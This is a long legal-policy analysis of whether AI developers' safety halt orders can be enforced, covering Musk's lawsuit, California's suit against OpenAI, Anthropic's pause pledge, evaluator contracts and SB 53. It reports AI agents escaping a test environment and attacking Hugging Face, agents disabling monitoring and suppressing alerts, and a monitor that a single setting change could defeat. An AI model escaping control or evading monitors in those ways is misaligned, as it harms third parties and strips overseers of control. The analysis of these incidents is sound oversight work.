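Members of the public can sue under section 5142 only if the attorney general authorises them. Otherwise they can petition him to act. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups wrote to Rob Bonta, the attorney general, asking him to revisit his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, though he had no obligation to do so. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says the groups believed that the testimony had revealed new evidence of governance failures.

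### Why Musk lost

The three-week trial took place in Oakland. The nine jurors served only as advisers because Musk's claims were of a kind that judges decide. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, they unanimously found that Musk had filed both claims after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, had expired. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict the same day, and WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

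The deadlines differed by claim. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, which seem to apply to the trust claim, the unjust enrichment claim and the claim against Microsoft, respectively. Musk filed in 2024, too late to sue over any harm before those dates. OpenAI's lawyers had told the jury that any trust ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing, and that he had known about the plans for a for-profit company.

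Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by hiring away its staff for a rival. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim.

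The court never decided on a remedy either. According to Schrager, who covered the trial for the Daily Journal, a damages expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced the verdict. As a result, nobody knows whether the judge would have supervised future releases.

Musk cannot pursue these two claims unless he wins an appeal. The result does not establish that OpenAI kept to its mission, or that donors have no right to enforce it. The trial left the ruling on standing in place, though no higher court has reviewed it. Musk lost because he sued too late, but the deadline would matter little in the Friday example, where the time for suing would start when the PBC defied the halt order, not when OpenAI first set up a for-profit company.

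### The state of the appeal

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested the appeal might be difficult to win. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and whether someone sued in time is largely a question of fact.

Musk also needs permission to appeal before the rest of the case ends, because a party in federal court can normally appeal only once the judge has decided the whole case. He and xAI still have antitrust, unfair-competition and false-advertising claims pending, and OpenAI has counterclaims against them. On 19 May, Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the two claims he had lost, which would allow him to appeal immediately.

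As of 10 August 2026, the judge had not granted this request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to a review of court filings through that date in Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary. The xAI appeal reported over the summer was in a separate trade secrets case.

The dispute may never produce an appellate ruling on charitable trusts. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle all the parties' claims, including those still without a final judgment. If mediation fails and Musk appeals, the Ninth Circuit could uphold the result based on the deadline alone.

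### The Hugging Face incident

California's lawsuit arose from a cyberattack in July 2026. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face reported it.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

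The group could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. On the public record, nobody issued a halt order, so the nonprofit had little to enforce, but the attorney general can sue without one.

### California's two legal theories

No court has tested the allegations in the complaint. The first theory relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

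This theory could give a halt order some indirect legal force. OpenAI has publicly said that its committee oversees safety and can stop a release. If the PBC released a model despite the committee's halt order, the attorney general could argue that these statements had misled the public. But the legal wrong would be the deception, so a company that had never advertised its committee's powers, or that announced it was overruling the committee, would be harder to sue on this basis.

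The second theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer system or an internet connection. It also says the potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

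OpenAI could respond that the agents harmed particular organisations, not the public. The complaint tries to answer this objection by listing other alleged targets, including code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

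Private claimants would face stricter conditions under both laws. Someone suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and someone suing over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury that the general public did not share. Hugging Face might meet both conditions, but a person who only feared next Monday's release would meet neither. Advocacy groups have sued AI companies to freeze their models, according to a headline in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, and standing will probably be one of their main difficulties.

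### The relief sought and OpenAI's reply

California wants an injunction and an order of abatement, which would require OpenAI to end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the nonprofit and one by the PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each misleading statement to each user as a violation. Even so, the injunction would probably affect OpenAI's testing more than the penalties would.

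OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said it would continue to work with the attorney general. OpenAI could use these changes to argue that an injunction is no longer necessary. The complaint already includes evidence against that argument, citing OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

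The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. The attorney general says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, a state investigator with subpoena power had trouble getting the facts four months after the incident, and an outsider trying to enforce a halt order over a weekend would have far more trouble.

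The case remains at its earliest stage. The latest report, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), describes comments Bonta made in his newsletter later in the week of the filing, but no further steps in court.

### The 2025 memorandum, the committee and SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute, and its opening paragraphs do not mention the 2025 memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee or SB 53, California's law on large AI developers. SB 53 could still become relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

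The attorney general avoids the memorandum's two main gaps by relying on general law. The PBC is not a party to the memorandum, and the memorandum does not state a remedy. He also does not have to prove that the committee issued an order or that the incident fell within its authority.

Unless California later brings the memorandum into the case, a win for the state would not decide whether the PBC must obey its safety committee, because the judge could find OpenAI's model testing unlawful without considering the approval right. A loss would not weaken the memorandum, and the attorney general could still bring a separate claim under it.

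The lawsuit may complicate the nonprofit's role as an enforcer. The complaint names the nonprofit as a defendant and refers to it and the PBC together as "OpenAI". While both are defending the case, the nonprofit has a reason to avoid saying publicly that the PBC ignored its committee, since the state could use that statement against them both.

### How an injunction compares with a halt order

A safety committee can order a halt on suspicion, and OpenAI's can do so even when a model has passed the company's own tests, but a claimant in court has to supply evidence. When Musk asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, the judge considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, and she refused in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to block the conversion if a trust did exist.

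The attorney general can get an injunction more easily. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a public authority enforcing a law that provides for injunctions needs to show that it will probably win. The court hearing the case then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant proves that an injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

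A halt order can take effect as soon as the committee issues it if management complies, but going to court can take months. Musk waited about three months for a decision on his request for a temporary injunction. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, the judge then offered an accelerated trial on the central claim for autumn 2025. The trial began only in April 2026. California sued four months after the attack. In the Friday example, only an emergency court order could arrive in time.

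A halt order from OpenAI's committee may not cover training or internal testing. An injunction can cover both if they break the law, and California's case is mainly about testing. An injunction can also bind employees and outside companies, possibly including a cloud provider, if they know about it and help a defendant violate it. But a judge can restrain only conduct connected to a legal wrong, while the committee can stop a lawful release if it considers the model too dangerous.

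Defying a halt order carries no penalty until someone with standing sues, whereas defying an injunction is contempt of court. In California's state courts, a judge can normally impose no more than a $1,000 fine and five days in jail for each act of contempt. The Unfair Competition Law allows a further penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of continuing conduct counts separately. OpenAI could easily afford these sums, so the threat of jail would probably do more to make its executives obey. In a federal case such as Musk's, however, a judge could set daily fines high enough to make disobedience expensive for the company.

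## Anthropic's pause pledge and other promises without a remedy

California can sue OpenAI because consumer-protection and nuisance law already give its attorney general a claim, but most of AI developers' promises about stopping give nobody such a claim. Anthropic pledged to pause its own work, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint board to approve deployments, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside its offices. Each of these commitments includes a safety check, but none gives anyone a clear right to enforce a halt.

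### Anthropic's pledge and its withdrawal

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safety requirements for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the requirements for a model's level.

Anthropic's pause pledge was more definite than most companies' policies because it named both a trigger and a duty to stop. But Anthropic made the pledge to the public rather than to a contracting party. Its own executives decided whether a model met the requirements, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A later version also let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards.

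Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This is a serious policy argument, but a pause now depends partly on Anthropic's market position, which the company assesses itself and a judge would struggle to review.

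Nobody had a good legal claim to stop Anthropic from changing its pause pledge. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it, but it is hard to reasonably rely on a policy that the company has reserved the right to amend. A deception claim would also be weak, since Anthropic publicly announced the change. Even California's SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

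### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose and remove some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trust's powers that Anthropic has made public do not include approving or blocking a model.

In the Friday example, the trustees could try to replace enough directors over the weekend to stop the release, as OpenAI's nonprofit could. Unlike the nonprofit, though, the trust apparently has no contract to enforce. Directors the trust appoints owe their duties to Anthropic and can disagree with the trustees about a release. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

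The trust might try suing as a shareholder. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of its shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit. The threshold is lower for some listed companies. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no reasonable person would have made it. A board that had considered the safety evidence and still approved Monday's release would probably win.

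A stock market listing would reveal more about the trust's position, because a company that lists in the United States must file its charter and describe the rights attached to its shares. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible listings. The important details in Anthropic's filing would be any right of the trust to veto specified actions and the size of the majority that could remove it.

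### The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board

In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a capability threshold, but not decisions to train them. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed.

A joint board avoids the problem that a company cannot sue itself. If OpenAI and Microsoft had made the board's approval a term of a contract between them, either could have sued the other for deploying a model without that approval. When OpenAI described the board, it did not mention such a contract or a penalty for ignoring the board.

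The two companies also had little reason to sue each other. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold products built on its models, so each company stood to gain from most of the other's releases. Members of the public, who had the most to gain from a halt, could not enforce the contract unless the companies had written that right into it.

The requirement for board approval may have failed to stop a deployment at least twice. In June 2024 the New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about Microsoft's tests of a new version of Bing in India. He said he had been told that Microsoft used an unreleased version of GPT-4 in the tests without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had used an early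 version.

The other case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told a senior colleague that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer told the colleague that he had not said that.

The allegation came up again at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of releasing the model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming facts at Molo's request, so his testimony does not establish that Altman avoided a review. Microsoft's lawyer challenged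 Schizer's expertise and emphasised that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion.

There is no public record of either company suing the other over these episodes. OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023. Natasha McCauley, then a director, testified that the board's concerns included dishonesty and resistance to oversight. He returned within days, and she resigned. The jury in Musk's case never ruled on the allegation.

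### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and have an outside auditor test them. An independent committee of the board should oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

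A determined committee could interpret its duty to ensure that the company fixes problems as authority to stop a release. But the signatories did not agree on what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious danger, and the full board could still overrule the committee. The accord also sets no standards for the auditors' independence and does not require companies to publish their reports.

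Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. If a signatory never appointed a committee, or ignored the one it had, no one could sue for breach of the accord. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators

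The accord's third layer, outside auditing, has already produced contracts. On 16 November 2026, the day California sued, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside a developer's offices and examine systems that it does not normally share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, in March 2026. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so that Anthropic was much less likely to monitor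 that activity. A safety committee could use evidence like this to justify a halt order.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
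| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; it cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the internal workings of models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some |

OpenAI keeps considerable control over access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can ask for more access but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property.

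Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

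Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the contracts in his newsletter, thezvi, but noted that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices and commitments. His criticism matters more for halt orders, because the evaluators might never find out if management ignored one.

The evaluators have more freedom over **publication**. Transluce controls the content of its report, although OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, and OpenAI cannot request removal just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

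An evaluator may still hesitate to use that freedom if it wants to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. As Reuters noted, they said in their report that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

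The escalation process is the most useful part of the Transluce agreement. Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee thus gets information that does not pass through management, which could help it decide whether to halt a release. But the full findings may arrive only after the six weeks are over, and Transluce has not described any deadline by which the committee must respond.

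None of the terms the evaluators and OpenAI have described lets an evaluator stop training or block a release. An evaluator could presumably sue if OpenAI broke a promise about access, but only over that promise. Transluce's damages would be small because it takes no payment for the work and would lose little money if OpenAI shut it out.

### Where evaluators' warnings could go

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for dealing with an evaluator's concerns. A developer could have no formal procedure, or evaluators could report to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent oversight body such as the board, or to a government agency.

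They recommend making a named senior employee accountable for the response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt. As assessments mature, evaluators should take especially serious concerns to a government body if the developer's own procedures fail.

Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples of oversight bodies. The same warning would have very different legal effects at the two companies, because OpenAI's committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's trust would have to act through the directors it appoints. A warning to a government agency would help only if the agency had the power to act on it.

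The evaluators have not asked for a right to halt. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for prompt, unfiltered communication with boards, tight limits on redaction and protection from retaliation. This restraint is sensible, because an evaluator that could block a release would face intense pressure from the developer and might lose its reputation for neutrality. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Someone other than the evaluators therefore needs the power to act on those findings.

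### A model halt clause

A short contract between the developer and an outside trust could supply that power. In plain words, it might read:

1. *Trigger.* The safety committee may issue a written halt notice when it reasonably believes that training, using or releasing a model could cause serious harm. If an outside evaluator asks for a notice, the committee must answer within 24 hours.
2. *Duty to stop.* The company must immediately stop the activities named in the notice and make every company it controls do the same. The halt lasts for 30 days, and the committee may renew it. Work needed to contain the danger may continue.
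3. *Enforcer.* The committee must send each notice to the trust and the company at the same time. The trust may sue in its own name and at the company's expense. The company cannot change this agreement without the trust's consent.
4. *Remedy.* The company accepts that money cannot repair a breach and that the Delaware Court of Chancery may order it to comply. It must also pay the trust an agreed sum for each day of breach.

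Because the trigger is the committee's reasonable belief, the trust in the Friday example would need to show the judge only the notice and some evidence that the committee had reasonable grounds for it. It would not have to prove over a weekend that the model was dangerous. The company could still challenge a notice that had no basis.

The second term covers training and internal use, while OpenAI's memorandum with California is unclear about both. It also covers subsidiaries, but only by requiring the parent company to control them. A cloud provider or a partner such as Microsoft would have to sign a similar agreement before the trust could sue it for breach.

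The trust should have no interest in the developer's profits and be independent of its management. That would avoid the weakness of the Deployment Safety Board, where the only possible claimants gained from releases. If the developer is a Delaware company, the trust should also own at least one share in it, so that section 122(18) covers the promise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already holds shares and could take on this role if Anthropic agreed to such a contract.

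The court order is the most important part of the remedy, and the company's admission would make it easier to obtain. Courts are less certain to enforce the daily payment. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the claimant's loss, and the trust itself would lose little money. English courts are more flexible, since they ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

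### The case for flexible promises

Developers can reasonably object to such a clause because the science of measuring these risks is still young. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the understanding of catastrophic risk was "nascent and developing rapidly", and that it would keep updating its assessments. A trigger drafted one year could be irrelevant the next, or could halt a harmless model because of a flawed test.

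A binding promise could also discourage caution. If every halt notice could lead to a lawsuit, a committee might hesitate to issue one, and the company might appoint members who seldom would. Charnock and colleagues describe a related problem with voluntary assessments, which can expose well-intentioned companies to legal risks while those that refuse to take part face none. Anthropic's argument about competitors also applies, because a contract that binds one developer does not slow the others.

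Companies do sometimes stop without a legal duty to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days after California sued, says the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions probably cost it revenue. A voluntary pause can be quicker and better targeted than a court order, since the people who know the system best decide what to stop.

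These are good reasons to make a halt short, renewable and open to challenge, as the model clause does, but weaker reasons to let management release itself from the promise, because it will most want that release when stopping is expensive. If Anthropic had signed such a contract in 2023, it could still have argued in 2026 that its competitors made a pause pointless, but it would have had to persuade the trust.

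## Laws that enforce a developer's own safety framework

A developer that refuses to sign a contract like the model halt clause may still have a legal duty to follow its own safety policy. California created such a duty in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the developer for breaking it. Defying a halt order therefore breaches SB 53 in itself only if the framework gives the committee the power to issue one.

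### What developers must publish

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it.

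The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against such risks, and the review before the developer releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

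Only one of the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover deals directly with internal safety bodies: "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." A developer could satisfy this by describing an independent committee with a veto, or by naming a vice-president who reports to the chief executive. The law does not require a committee, independence from management or the power to order a halt.

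When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments under the framework and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

California had considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators also weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure. An earlier version, described in a California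 Assembly analysis, required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Such an audit could have revealed that a developer had defied a halt order, but the final law does not require one.

### Penalties and who can sue

Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat a forbidden release as one violation or as a new one each day.

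Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. SB 53's penalty section does not mention injunctions, but the act preserves remedies available under existing law. He could therefore seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, as he is already doing against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

A private claimant who had lost money or property because of the breach might try the same approach. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed an unfair-competition claim based on a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under that law directly. A developer would argue that SB 53 reserves enforcement for the attorney general. A safety committee could not sue even if that argument failed, because the committee loses no money when management ignores it.

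### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 offers a quicker remedy to employees who report safety problems. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

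Large developers must also give employees an anonymous reporting channel. An employee who files a report receives monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary injunction, and the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. An appeal does not suspend the order. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

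These rules partly address a problem with OpenAI's memorandum, which does not require anyone to tell the attorney general that management has defied the committee. In the Friday example, a safety engineer could call his office on Saturday, and the company could not lawfully punish the engineer for it. But the final amendments removed contractors from the protection, and an outside director on a safety committee is probably not an employee. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An injunction protecting the engineer's job also would not stop the release.

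### The Friday example under SB 53

Suppose the developer's framework includes this sentence: "The company will not release a model while a halt order from the safety committee is in force." Releasing a model during a halt would then violate SB 53. The attorney general would have to prove only that the committee had issued a halt order and that the company released the model while the order was in force, and would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

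If the framework only requires the committee to review each release, management could let the committee review a model, overrule its halt order, and still comply with the framework. The halt order would then have no legal force of its own under SB 53.

The transparency report could still cause trouble for management. If the committee's objection came from a risk assessment under the framework, the company would have to publish a summary of that assessment and its results when it released the model. It would risk a penalty if it left out the adverse finding.

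Management might also try to change the framework. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material modification and the reasons for it, and does not require advance notice. The company could remove the committee's veto on Saturday, release the model on Monday and publish the new framework weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it. I expect a court would find that persuasive, but the company could avoid the argument by publishing the new framework just before it releases the model.

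### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their published rules, so each additional rule adds legal risk and gives them a reason to publish less. A developer that publishes a committee's veto can face a penalty for ignoring it, a risk that a competitor avoids by never mentioning a veto.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it needs under the EU's code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

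Not For Private Gain called the newer framework "watered-down" and listed several commitments that appear only in the older one. The table includes the main differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent rule |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
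| Internal use | Covers internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art | Covers internal use only in some cases |
| Release decisions | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision | Refers readers to the older framework for details |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and require reports | Receives material changes to the framework "for oversight" |
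| Loss of control | Not one of the main risk categories | One of four risk categories, and one of the three for which OpenAI currently estimates risks |

Neither framework gives the committee the power to halt a release. OpenAI's memorandum with California does, but it sets no penalty, whereas SB 53 penalizes developers that violate their own frameworks. If OpenAI's PBC defied the committee, the nonprofit might be able to sue for breach of contract, but the attorney general would have no straightforward claim under SB 53.

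The attorney general could argue that SB 53 also applies to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, since the law defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI would answer that it has designated a different document. Even if the attorney general won that argument, the Preparedness Framework would help him only if the full board had reversed management's decision, because it does not give the committee the power to do so.

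He might have a stronger case under a rule in the newer framework. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards, and to document why it considers the risks acceptable. A halt order would be evidence that the risks were too high. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, partly through "holistic judgment", so a missing justification would be easier to prove than a mistaken one.

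OpenAI has not said that it wrote a narrower framework to limit its liability, and it has other plausible reasons for having two. The older framework has its own definitions of risk and does not depend on the computing thresholds in the law. The newer one also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the older one does not treat as main categories. Still, a company worried about penalties would have good reason to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

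### The Midas Project's allegations

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times. The allegations concern a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The Frontier Governance Framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It treats harmful manipulation as a category still under development. According to Forlini, OpenAI's reports on the three models assigned no tiers. The company had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework instead, and the Midas Project objected that this left out loss of control.

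OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices met particular regulatory requirements.

The newer framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. In it, OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. But SB 53 requires a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework, so if OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it did not assess Astra for this, it would have to explain why an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable two months after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The complaint about harmful manipulation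 is weaker, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not clearly cover such manipulation.

The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty itself and has to persuade the attorney general to act. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it was "totally up to" companies to choose their rules, as long as they then followed them. The dispute also shows that developers have an incentive to publish less. OpenAI would have been less exposed to the loss-of-control allegation if its framework had omitted that category, as its older one did. SB 53 limits how much a developer can leave out, because the framework must address the ten subjects, but it sets few minimum standards for what the developer has to promise.

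### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face also revealed a gap in SB 53's rules on reporting incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered the omission a mistake. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must also report when a model deceives them, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

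OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Better incident reporting would help the state learn more about what had gone wrong, but it would not make management obey a halt order.

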